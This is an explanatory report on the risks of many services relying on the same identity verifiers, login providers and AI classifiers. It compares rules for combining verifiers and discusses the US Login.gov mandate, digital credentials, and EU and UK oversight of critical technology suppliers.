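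The same data show better signs of a common tendency, as all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. These are older models, and the study doesn't establish whether newer ones do the same. Spiro also checked whether the models had influenced human forecasters after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch. After accounting for the general movement towards the right answer, Spiro found no clear influence. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

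### How the risks differ from those of identity providers

The Microsoft signing key that Storm-0558 stole could open essentially any mailbox. An AI classifier has no equivalent, because an input that fools it at one service may fail at another with a stricter threshold, or stop working after an update. But the company running the classifier still has ordinary passwords and keys to protect, and an intruder who could change the model or its settings could affect every customer's decisions.

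Classifiers also make errors when they are working normally, so one wrongly removed comment is almost no evidence of a problem, whereas one signature with no matching sign-in is strong evidence of a break-in. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. A newspaper that checks 500 decisions by hand would expect to find 15 errors instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. If 40 customers pooled samples of that size, they would expect 600 errors instead of 400, an unmistakable increase. The provider has the best chance of noticing a gradual decline, but only if its customers report mistakes or it pays people to check its classifier's decisions.

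An update can correct errors for every customer at once, without the installations that Estonia's cardholders needed. But it can also change decisions that nobody had complained about. For example, if a forum removes comments that score above 0.8, and a new version of the classifier gives the same comments slightly higher scores, the forum will remove more of them without having changed its rule. Services that run their own copies of a model can decide when to accept an update, but they also have to install each fix themselves.

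Changing vendors is a less reliable remedy for a weak classifier than for a compromised identity provider. DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates elsewhere, but a classifier's competitors may share its weakness if they learned from similar data or if the task has become harder for everyone. In a 2025 study in *Science*, several tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA missed some AI-designed proteins. The developers then patched the tools to address the problem, but a DNA supplier that had only switched from one tool to another might still have had it.

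### Identity checks for access to AI models

The two kinds of dependence can occur together when an AI developer checks who its users are. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies use user vetting and know-your-customer checks to limit access to trusted people. They don't name the verifiers, so their account doesn't show whether several developers rely on the same one.

If several AI developers use the same identity verifier, a false identity that gets past it for one developer could probably open accounts at the others. An outage could stop new users from getting access to restricted models at several companies at once. A researcher whom the face check wrongly rejects could lose access to all of those models, even though competing firms make them. Sharing a verifier would also have an advantage if the developers reported their bans to it, because it might recognise a banned person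 who applied to another developer under a new name.

The verifier could in turn depend on one of those developers. If it used the developer's model to read identity documents, a fault in that model could interrupt the checks that control access to the same model.

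## Whether several verifiers are safer than one

Whether extra verifiers make a service safer depends mostly on how it combines their answers. Suppose a bank accepts anyone approved by at least one of five verifiers, and each verifier independently accepts 1% of forgeries. A forger who can try all five succeeds 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99^5), almost five times as often as against a single verifier. If the bank instead requires everyone to be approved by the same two verifiers, the forger succeeds only 0.01% of the time (0.01²).

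The second figure holds only if the two verifiers make unrelated mistakes. If the second verifier accepts 60% of the forgeries that fool the first, the forger succeeds 0.6% of the time, 60 times as often as when the mistakes are unrelated. The 60% is an assumption, chosen to show how much shared mistakes matter.

A service can also divide its users among verifiers, so that each person must use a particular one. This leaves the average share of accepted forgeries at 1%, but limits how many people a single failure can affect.

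### What each rule protects

The table assumes that each verifier accepts 1% of forgeries and refuses 2% of honest people, with independent errors.

| Rule | Forgeries accepted | Honest people refused | If one verifier stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier for everyone | 1% | 2% | Everyone is shut out |
| Approval from any of five | 4.9% | 3 in a billion | Users can try the other four |
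| Approval from both of two | 0.01% | 4% | Everyone is shut out |
| Users divided among five | 1% | 2% | One user in five is shut out |

The any-of rule, which accepts anyone who passes at least one check, rejects the fewest honest people but accepts the most forgers. Three in a billion is far too optimistic an estimate of how often an honest person would fail all five checks, since someone who can't see whether a licence is in the frame may fail them all for the same reason. Shared mistakes also help the service, because if the five verifiers were identical, a forger would gain nothing by trying all of them, and the acceptance rate for forgeries would fall back to 1%.

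When passing any one verifier is enough, a single weak verifier can undermine several good ones. If four verifiers each accept 1% of forgeries and a fifth accepts 14%, roughly the rate for the weaker products in the 2025 DHS tests, a forger who tries all five succeeds 17% of the time. The same applies to signing keys, which is why the break-in at DigiNotar exposed Google's users even though Google was not a DigiNotar customer.

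Requiring two approvals protects best against forgery, but it doubles the refusals, and an outage at either verifier blocks every applicant. It also leaves copies of each applicant's documents in two places. If each verifier has a 1% chance of leaking its records in a given year, the applicant's chance of exposure rises to about 2%.

Dividing users among verifiers works well against outages and stolen records. In the earlier example of 100 services, four verifiers with 25 services each did much better under the square rule than one verifier with all 100. But dividing users limits forgery only if applicants can't choose their verifier. A thief with a scan of a woman's licence will apply through whichever verifier is easiest to fool, even if she has always used another. The service can refuse to open a second account in her name, but that doesn't help if she doesn't already have one.

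A compromise is to require approval from any two of three verifiers. With independent errors, this accepts 0.03% of forgeries, refuses 0.12% of honest people and keeps working if one verifier goes down, so it beats a single verifier in every column of the table. But much of the gain against forgery depends on independence. If each verifier accepts 60% of the forgeries that fool either of the others, the two-of-three rule accepts between 0.6% and 1.4%, depending on how often all three fail together, which could be more than a single verifier accepts.

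### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers of safety-critical software similarly hoped that errors would be independent in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

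Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Using several programs still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with roughly 700 for an average single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have been more than 600-fold.

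When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time, much less than the 60% assumed above. This doesn't show that 60% is too pessimistic for identity checks, because the inputs were random. A forger looks for inputs that the checks get wrong, and can keep using one after finding it.

Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and some of his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed their method properly. Their criticisms included the students' inexperience and the limited acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that their critics' own experiments had also used students and produced coincident failures. They added that they had never claimed multiple versions were useless, only that engineers could not assume independence when calculating reliability. The criticism is relevant to how often versions written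 by professional teams would fail together, but it doesn't justify assuming that their failures would be independent.

### Why separate teams fail together

Programs written separately can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, like the very good forgeries in the earlier example of two document checkers. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained this mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Any variation in difficulty makes the variance positive, so joint failures are more common than they would be if the programs failed independently.

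Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to teams that use different methods. A covariance replaces the variance and measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all forgeries are edited photographs and half are printed cards. One checker misses 9% of the edited photographs and 1% of the printed cards, and another does the reverse. Each misses 5% overall, so if their errors were independent, 0.25% of forgeries would get past both. Only 0.09% do, because each checker catches nearly all of the type that the other misses more often. A service that requires two approvals should therefore look for verifiers that examine different evidence, such as a photograph of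 the card and the signature on a passport chip. Two rival companies that judge the same photograph are less likely to catch each other's misses, and language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Verifiers' models may also fail together because they learned from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They are mainly concerned with a qualified person whom every firm rejects, but the mathematics also applies to a forgery that every verifier accepts.

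One solution is to train each model on its own random share of the data. If each share is large enough to produce an accurate model, the models' errors on any given person are independent. If one model would have a 5% chance of getting that person wrong, all three would do so about 0.01% of the time. But three models need three times as much data as one.

The paper's more surprising method trains every model on the same data but changes the random choices that training usually involves, such as the model's starting values. This helps if the mistakes come mainly from those choices and not from the data. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by requiring pointwise replicability. If a developer keeps the random choices fixed and retrains on fresh data, the model must give the same answer about a given person with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is small.

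Let q be the chance that a single model gets the person wrong, and suppose it is below one half. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the draw of the data, the chance that all k models get the person wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the expression in brackets is 0.2, so the limit is 4% for two models, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five. The models may do better than these limits, but up to one dataset in ten could be so unrepresentative that the guarantee doesn't apply.

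Requiring consistency across datasets produces diversity because it confines most mistakes to a minority of unlucky random choices, and several fresh draws are unlikely to all land there. But the data this requires grows at least roughly with 1/ρ², so a ρ of 1% means something like 10,000 times as much data, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Cohen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data is usually the better choice unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

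They also prove that no training method can always make up for missing information. Suppose one honest applicant in 1,000 has a rare type of licence, and the training data cover 1,000 random applicants. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the data has that licence, in which case every model trained on the data may refuse everyone who does. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants, however many models the developer trains. This is a good reason to test whether verifiers were trained on different cases before counting them as separate safeguards.

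The results assume that future cases come from the same population as the training data. A forger who invents a new method breaks that assumption, and every verifier's training data may lack examples of the method. The theorems cover models trained from scratch for yes-or-no decisions, while models built on a shared pretrained component are largely left to future work. Dividing the data also removes the broad view that helps a shared verifier spot fraud rings.

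### The Login.gov mandate

The US government is now deciding how many verifiers its own websites should use. On August 31, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told federal agencies to make Login.gov the universal sign-on for public services (Vought, 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*). OMB oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

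The memorandum requires agencies to offer Login.gov as an authentication option on every covered website, which a law already required. But for identity proofing, agencies must use Login.gov unless they determine that it doesn't suit a particular service, for example because of that service's risks or users. The rules cover websites where people act for themselves, and exempt those that serve only businesses or other representatives. The defence department, intelligence agencies and national security systems are also exempt.

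An agency that can't offer Login.gov in time must explain why, with a personal certification from its head that also goes to Congress. Counted from the memorandum's date, the main deadlines are:

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2026 | Agencies | List all public websites that require people to sign in |
| December 29, 2026 | NIST | Publish help with assessing identity risks |
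| February 27, 2027 | GSA | Publish a guide to using Login.gov and hold an industry day |
| April 28, 2027 | Agencies | Assess the risks of each service and choose how strict its checks should be |
| August 31, 2027 | Agencies | Offer Login.gov for services that OMB has designated as high-impact |
| End of February 2028 | Agencies | Report how many people use each provider on those sites and how well it performs |
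| August 31, 2028 | Agencies | Offer Login.gov on all remaining covered websites |

Agencies may keep another provider where Login.gov can't fully meet a need, for example because young people and Americans living abroad have few official records. They may also keep one if removing it would burden a large group who already rely on it. Agencies must phase out providers that fit neither exception, and where they keep one, they must promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts. Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* points out that the memorandum doesn't bar commercial rivals such as ID.me and CLEAR, and that Medicare.gov already lets users choose.

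Vought's case for a single sign-on is mostly about convenience and cost. People currently need several accounts, and agencies pay to verify people whom other agencies have already verified. Some agencies pay companies to check facts against the government's own records. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that buying identity tools centrally makes them cheaper, and that the public should never have to leave a .gov website to deal with the government.

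Burris told Congress that at least 25.2% of the fraud attempts Socure documented against government targets hit more than one agency, and argued that if each programme chooses its identity checks separately, fraud rings will keep finding the weakest one. His argument supports sharing information about attacks, which agencies could do without all using the same verifier. Burris himself warned that when many organisations trust one determination, the risk spreads to all of them.

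The memorandum doesn't require agencies to keep a backup sign-in method for outages. An agency could meet every deadline and still have to turn everyone away whenever Login.gov stopped working.

### The case for competing providers

In *Cyberattacks Expose the Risks of Centralized Digital IDs*, Fund (2026) argues that a single federal login is convenient, but that a breach or outage could lock Americans out of several services at once. He wants the government to enforce strict privacy and security standards but let certified providers compete, so that none becomes indispensable. His examples include recent attacks on JPMorgan Chase and several federal agencies. These show that large organisations remain vulnerable, but not that several smaller providers would have been safer.

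Critics have stronger evidence in Login.gov's record. In 2023, GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled other agencies by claiming that Login.gov met a NIST standard for identity proofing when it did not. GAO reports that Login.gov began offering proofing that met the standard in October 2024. But by May 2025, accounts that looked fraudulent had passed that process, and Login.gov's anti-fraud team expected such attempts to become much more sophisticated. In GAO's earlier survey of 21 agencies, nine reported technical problems, including high failure rates, a lack of fraud controls and too little information about sign-ins. GSA has since published plans for improvement, but GAO says GSA still hasn't agreed deadlines with the agencies for fixing their specific problems.

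These findings show that Login.gov makes mistakes, but they don't show that its rivals make fewer. A fair comparison would require sending the same honest applicants and forgeries through each provider. The performance reports due in 2028 may help, but they will compare different groups of users, so a provider could have a low pass rate because it refuses too many honest people or because more criminals try to use it.

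Other critics object to government competition on principle. RealClearPolicy's *GAO Confirms Login.gov Waste* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that the government should not promote its own service in a market with many private options. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says commercial products receive security fixes quickly. By contrast, Kuttner's *Identity Crisis* (2026) argues that agencies should not make citizens go through a for-profit company. When Kuttner looked for his father's public Second World War service record, ID.me required his Social Security number, a photo of his licence or passport, and a selfie.

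Both camps have a financial interest in the outcome. NOTUS's *The Government and Private Companies Are in a Tug-of-War* reports that ID.me lobbied on a congressional provision directing GSA to open government logins to commercial providers, and sought stronger versions in law. The company also has a Treasury contract worth more than $1 billion, awarded in January 2026 without competition. GSA charges agencies for Login.gov, so its revenue grows as more of them use the service. Login.gov's suppliers, including LexisNexis and Burris's employer, Socure, also benefit. The arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give less weight to any provider's claims about its own performance.

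The dispute doesn't divide neatly along party lines. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren want more use of Login.gov, which the Trump administration is also promoting. Yet FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (2026) reports that the administration's Treasury Department began requiring ID.me in late October for TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem electronic savings bonds. The senators asked the Treasury to delay the change until at least after the 2027 tax deadline, because many bondholders are older people who may struggle with it. ID.me replied that it had consistently outperformed the alternatives in customer service, access and fighting fraud.

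### Which rule each proposal follows

"Let providers compete" can mean that every agency accepts all certified providers, or that each agency picks one. These arrangements have very different effects.

| Arrangement | Rule | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login.gov alone at every agency | One verifier | One place to make repairs and see fraud | One failure reaches every agency |
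| Login.gov plus another provider that the user may choose | Any of two | A way in after a refusal or outage | Forgers can choose the weaker provider |
| Every agency accepts all certified providers | Any of many | Most alternatives for honest users | The weakest provider affects every agency |
| Each agency picks its own provider | Services divided among verifiers | A failure reaches only some agencies | People must enrol several times |
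| Login.gov approval plus the agency's own fraud check | Both required | A second chance to catch a forgery | More refusals of honest people |

The IRS now lets taxpayers use either Login.gov or ID.me. If each independently accepted 1% of forgeries and refused 2% of honest people, letting people try both would raise a forger's chance of success to about 2% but cut honest refusals to 0.04%. That could be a good tradeoff for a tax agency that examines returns before paying refunds, but it would be a worse one for a service that pays out immediately.

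OMB addresses the danger of a weaker second provider by requiring agencies that keep one to try to match its level of assurance to Login.gov's. This prevents an obvious mismatch, but products that claim to meet the same standard can differ greatly in practice, as the DHS tests showed.

The memorandum also contains a modest version of the rule requiring two approvals. If an agency wants more protection against fraud, OMB tells it to add checks in its own system wherever practical instead of rejecting Login.gov's credentials. These checks can use evidence that Login.gov lacks, such as a sudden change to the bank account that receives someone's benefits, so they are more likely to catch what Login.gov misses than a second examination of the same licence.

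Another provision could move Login.gov towards the any-of rule. Vought asks GSA to explore letting Login.gov inherit credentials from commercial providers, so that someone whom a company has already verified need not start again. If GSA adopted this widely, a forger could choose which of those companies to try to deceive, and a false approval by any one of them could become a Login.gov approval that every agency accepts. Agencies might not notice the change, because each would still see Login.gov as a single provider.

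Competing providers may also share suppliers, so their checks can be less separate than the number of providers suggests. GAO lists four outside checks in Login.gov's remote process, and LexisNexis runs three of them, covering the document, the person's data and the phone number. If LexisNexis failed, a competing provider that also relied on it might fail at the same time as Login.gov.

The critics' argument is therefore strongest for outages and wrongful refusals, because a second provider gives honest people another way to get verified, even if it is somewhat worse than the first. The argument is weakest for forgery, because each additional provider an agency accepts gives forgers another chance. Competition could still reduce forgery if it made every provider better, but neither side has produced evidence on how large that effect would be.

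### Several issuers of proof that someone is a person

Websites that want to know only whether a user is human also face the choice between one verifier and many. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a digital credential that would prove a user is human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would try to give each person at most one. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym at each website, so neither the websites nor the issuer could connect the person's activities.

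The paper favours having several issuers. A sole issuer could exclude people from much of the internet, by mistake or on purpose, and would have great power over everyone who needed its credential. If there were several, someone who distrusts the government or lacks its documents could get a credential from another issuer. Websites could also rely on the other issuers if one failed.

A drawback of having several issuers is that one person can get a credential from each. If a website accepts five issuers, a user could open five accounts and vote five times in an online poll. That may be tolerable for a site trying to stop someone from running 10,000 fake accounts, but it is much less suitable when each person should get exactly one payment or vote.

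A single provider can enforce a stricter limit on how many accounts each person holds. *Next ConMon Meeting*, a notice to Login.gov's partner agencies, announces that each user may now keep only one identity-verified account across all the services that require one. Several issuers would have to compare their records of who holds a credential to enforce the same limit. This would create another shared system with information about everyone, though cryptography might reduce how much the issuers had to reveal.

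A website that accepts several issuers also follows an any-of rule, because a credential from any one of them is enough. If a bot operator tricks one careless issuer into granting thousands of credentials, those credentials will work at every website that accepts that issuer. A website can stop accepting the issuer, but this will also shut out its honest users, as happened to DigiNotar's customers when browsers stopped trusting its certificates.

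A website could instead require credentials from two different issuers and accept each credential only once. With five issuers, nobody could open more than two accounts, and a bot operator would have to deceive two issuers. But anyone who could get a credential from only one issuer could not open an account.

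## Technical and regulatory limits on a shared failure

A service can limit the damage from a shared failure without changing how many verifiers it uses. The options range from asking applicants for harder-to-fake evidence to having regulators inspect the largest providers. Each remedy works against only some failures and makes services depend on something new.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Main new dependency |
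|---|---|---|
| Credentials signed by the issuer | Forged documents | The issuer's keys and enrolment checks |
| Deleting or tokenising scans | Theft of records | The key or database that links tokens to people |
| Certificate Transparency | Forged website certificates | Log operators, and someone who reads the logs |
| Short-lived assertions | Stolen assertions and sessions | A login provider that is always running |
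| Signing keys kept in hardware | Copied keys | The hardware's manufacturer |
| A second check by the service | False or forged approvals | A channel the intruder doesn't control |
| Supervision of critical providers | Mainly outages | The regulators' choice of providers |

### Passport chips and mobile licences

A passport chip stores the holder's details and portrait along with a digital signature from the issuing country. The country calculates a hash of each item, which is a short value that changes if anyone alters the item even slightly, and signs the list of hashes. The verifier recalculates the hashes from the data it receives and checks the signature with the country's public key. A generated portrait has a different hash from the original, so it fails the check however realistic it looks.

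The signature proves that the data are genuine, but not that the real chip is present, because an exact copy carries the same signature. Many passports therefore also contain a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier sends a random number, and only a chip with the key can respond correctly. If a verifier skipped this check and stored the data it read, someone who stole the data could reuse them at any other verifier that also skipped the check.

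A mobile driving licence works in a similar way, with the private key held on the phone. It also lets the holder reveal one item at a time. An adult website could receive the signed statement "over 18" and only the hashes of everything else. Hashes alone would not hide a birth date, because 110 years contain only about 40,000 dates and the website could hash them all to find the match. The issuer prevents this by adding a random number to each item before hashing it, and the phone reveals that number only when it reveals the item.

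### The European wallet

A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. The wallet is an optional phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official as saying on December 2 that practically no country would be ready. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

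The wallet therefore has no Europe-wide record of fraud or outages to judge it by. The closest precedent is Estonia's identity cards, whose chips were found to have a flaw in 2017.

Enrolment is a weak point. If a state let people set up a wallet from home with a licence photo and a selfie, an impostor who fooled that check once would receive a genuine credential that every service accepts. Reading a passport chip or requiring a visit to an office would make this harder. A stolen phone is less dangerous if the thief can't unlock the wallet, but the owner still has to report the theft and the issuer has to cancel the credential. A thief with the issuer's signing key could create credentials for people who don't exist, and replacing the key might mean reissuing everyone's credentials.

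Signed credentials also do little to prevent forgery if a service still accepts photographs, because a forger will send a photo instead. Few banks could refuse photos altogether, since some applicants have no passport or suitable phone, but banks could set lower limits on accounts opened with a photo.

Signatures help more immediately in an outage, because a service that already has the issuer's public key can check a credential without contacting the issuer. Korean banks kept accepting mobile IDs issued before the Daejeon fire. But a service that can't fetch the latest list of cancelled credentials may accept a cancelled one from a phone stolen that morning.

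### Deleting scans

A thief can't steal a scan that the verifier has already deleted. If IDScan.net had deleted scans after 30 days instead of keeping them by default, Brian Krebs's scan would have been gone about nine months before the intruder reportedly got in.

Deletion is much less effective against an intruder who stays and copies new scans as they arrive. The table is based on 21 million scans a month, which is roughly IDScan.net's estimated volume, and on an intruder who copies everything. The retention periods are invented.

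| Scans kept for | Stolen in one day of access | Stolen in five months of access |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 757 million | 861 million |
| 30 days | 22 million | 126 million |
| One day | 1.4 million | 106 million |

Cutting data retention from three years to one day reduces the amount of data an intruder can steal in one day by more than 99%, but the amount they can steal over five months by only 88%, so a verifier that deletes data quickly still needs to detect intruders quickly.

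Some laws limit how much a company can delete. American rules require a bank to keep for five years a description of the identity document it relied on, but not a copy. EU anti-money-laundering rules require copies. Each bank could keep its customers' copies and have the verifier delete its own, which would spread the scans among 100 banks rather than leave them all with the verifier. A single theft would then affect fewer people, though some of those banks may have weaker security than the verifier.

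Customers also have trouble confirming that a verifier has deleted everything, including backups and copies sent to other companies. Deleting the verifier's copies would not have protected the Discord users whose documents were stolen in a breach involving a support contractor.

### Replacing numbers with tokens

Tokenisation replaces a sensitive value, such as a licence number, with a stand-in called a token. The verifier can use a random string as the token and keep the link to the real number in a separate, better protected database. Or it can calculate the token from the number with a secret key, so that the same number always produces the same token. The verifier can then spot a licence number used under several names without storing the number.

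The secret key is essential because a US Social Security number has only nine digits. If tokens were made without one, a thief could calculate the token for every possible number, at most a billion, and look up the stolen tokens in the results. A thief who steals the key along with the tokens can do the same.

Faces are harder to tokenise because two selfies of the same person are never identical, so a token that requires an exact match would change with each selfie. To find one face behind 100 applications, a verifier has to keep a mathematical summary of each face that allows approximate matches. Deleting those summaries protects honest customers' privacy but also helps a fraudster who returns under another name.

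### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's forged Google certificate worked because a certificate authority could issue one without Google finding out. Under Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after that attack, the authority submits each certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject certificates without enough receipts. As a result, either a forged certificate appears in the logs, where the website's owner can find it, or most browsers reject it.

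The logs are designed so that their operators can't quietly remove an entry. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, which it signs and publishes. Changing any certificate changes that final value. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator needs to supply only one neighbouring hash at each level, or about 30 hashes for a billion certificates. Auditors can check that each new version of the log still contains everything in the previous one.

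In September 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had logged a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites. They appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, more than a year after the first was logged. Nobody has reported any misuse.

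### Why login assertions are harder to log

A similar public log of sign-ins would reveal who used which bank or clinic, and when. Disguising the names would protect privacy but make the log harder to check. A company can watch for certificates in its own name, but few people would read a list of their own sign-ins. A certificate lasts for weeks or months, so an alert can still prevent harm, but an assertion may last only minutes, and the intruder could finish before anyone looked. A few browser makers can enforce the rule for almost every website, but no similar group exists for sign-ins.

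A provider and a service could compare records privately instead. Each assertion can carry a unique identifier, so the service could report the identifiers it has accepted and the provider could look for any it never issued. Microsoft was in a good position to do this in 2023, since it ran both the login system and the mailboxes that Storm-0558 opened. When the provider and the service are separate companies, the provider learns more about what its users do. An intruder who controls the provider's records could also add the missing entries, and the intruder at DigiNotar did tamper with the company's logs.

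### Assertions that expire quickly

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen assertion or session token. In the Okta breach, the attempt on BeyondTrust came within 30 minutes of the upload, so a one-hour limit might not have stopped it, but a five-minute limit probably would have. Short lifetimes don't help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign new assertions.

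Short sessions also make outages worse. If users sign in at evenly spread times and must renew their sessions every L hours, an outage of d hours locks out about d/L of them. A 47-minute outage, like Google's in 2020, would lock out roughly 10% of users with eight-hour sessions and everyone with 15-minute sessions. Another approach is to tie the session to a private key on the user's device, so that a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Sessions can then last longer, but an intruder who controls the device can still use them.

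### Keys in hardware

A hardware security module is a device that signs messages without releasing the private key. Such a device didn't stop DigiNotar's intruder from signing forgeries. But once the provider has removed an intruder, the intruder can't sign new forgeries, whereas a thief who has copied a key can keep signing until every service stops trusting that key.

Regular replacement limits the damage from a copied key. If a provider replaces its keys every 90 days and services stop accepting the old ones on time, a stolen key is useful for at most 90 days. Replacement needs to be automatic and well tested, or it may cause the kind of outage that led Microsoft to stop replacing its keys. The hardware can also be faulty, as Estonia's chips were.

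### A second check before high-value actions

A service can repeat or add a check when someone attempts a high-risk action, such as changing the bank account that receives a pension. This can catch both an impostor who fooled the verifier and an intruder with a forged assertion. The IRS's later checks stopped most of the suspicious tax returns in the Get Transcript fraud, though an instant payment service would have much less time to examine a request.

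The second check has to use something the intruder doesn't control. An emailed code is useless if the intruder used the forged assertion to open the mailbox, and another assertion from the same provider is no better if the provider's signing key has been stolen. A code from a device that the bank registered separately, or a waiting period with a letter to the customer's old address, would be stronger. These measures add delay and may exclude some people, so services usually reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse.

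### Europe's list of critical providers

The remedies so far are voluntary for companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, lets regulators directly oversee technology suppliers that much of the industry relies on.

Each financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from the EU's securities regulator, explains that supervisors used these registers to identify critical suppliers. The supervisors assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it, then gave it a chance to respond. Because the registers also list subcontractors behind critical services, supervisors could use them to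 find out whether several banks' verifiers buy the same face-matching model, the information needed to estimate β in the model described earlier.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and the data-centre company Equinix. None specialises in identity verification or mainly develops AI models, but Microsoft sells the identity service Entra ID, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell access to AI models. The list doesn't specify services, so it doesn't show how closely supervisors will examine a particular login system or model.

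Identity verifiers and AI developers could join the list. DORA covers digital and data services supplied on a continuing basis, which is broad enough for both, and it counts reliance through subcontractors as well as direct contracts. Meeting the threshold for designation would be harder. If an identity-proofing company went down, banks could not open some new accounts but could still make payments. The case for designation would be stronger for a login provider whose failure locked staff or customers out of existing accounts.

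Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on December 2 expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Suppliers can request designation under DORA, but officials gave no timetable.

### What EU supervisors can require

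Under DORA, the lead supervisor for a critical provider can demand information, investigate, inspect, and recommend changes, including to how the provider uses subcontractors. Within 60 days, the provider must either say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. Supervisors can't directly order it to comply. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or stop using the service, which would be drastic if the banks had no alternative.

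A provider that fails to supply information or cooperate with an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

It is too early to say whether this oversight prevents failures. In their first annual report, the regulators attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That supports supervising suppliers, but it isn't evidence that supervision works. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that the regulators could have limited control over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

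DORA also affects suppliers that are not on the list, through their customers' contracts. A bank that relies on an identity verifier for a critical function must secure the right to inspect it and have a plan for ending the arrangement. The bank remains responsible for the risk whether or not the verifier is on the list.

### The British regime

Britain's regime for critical third parties applies a narrower test. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that the Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure in the services it provides to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any suppliers until July 2026, when it chose Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

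On November 17, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its designated critical third parties, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The nine designated companies include no specialist identity verifier or company that mainly develops AI models. Oversight covers only those of their services that matter to the whole financial system, so Microsoft's designation doesn't necessarily bring its AI models under supervision.

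| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European financial regulators | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| Companies designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist identity verifiers | None | None |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |
| Main demands | Information, inspections, responses to recommendations | Information, testing, self-assessments, incident reports |
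| Strongest step | Make financial firms stop using the service | Restrict or ban services to financial firms |

The British rules are more specific about preparing for failure. A designated company must test how its important services would cope with severe disruption, and must report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers. Such reports would help an identity provider's customers, since several of the earlier breaches left customers uncertain for days or weeks.

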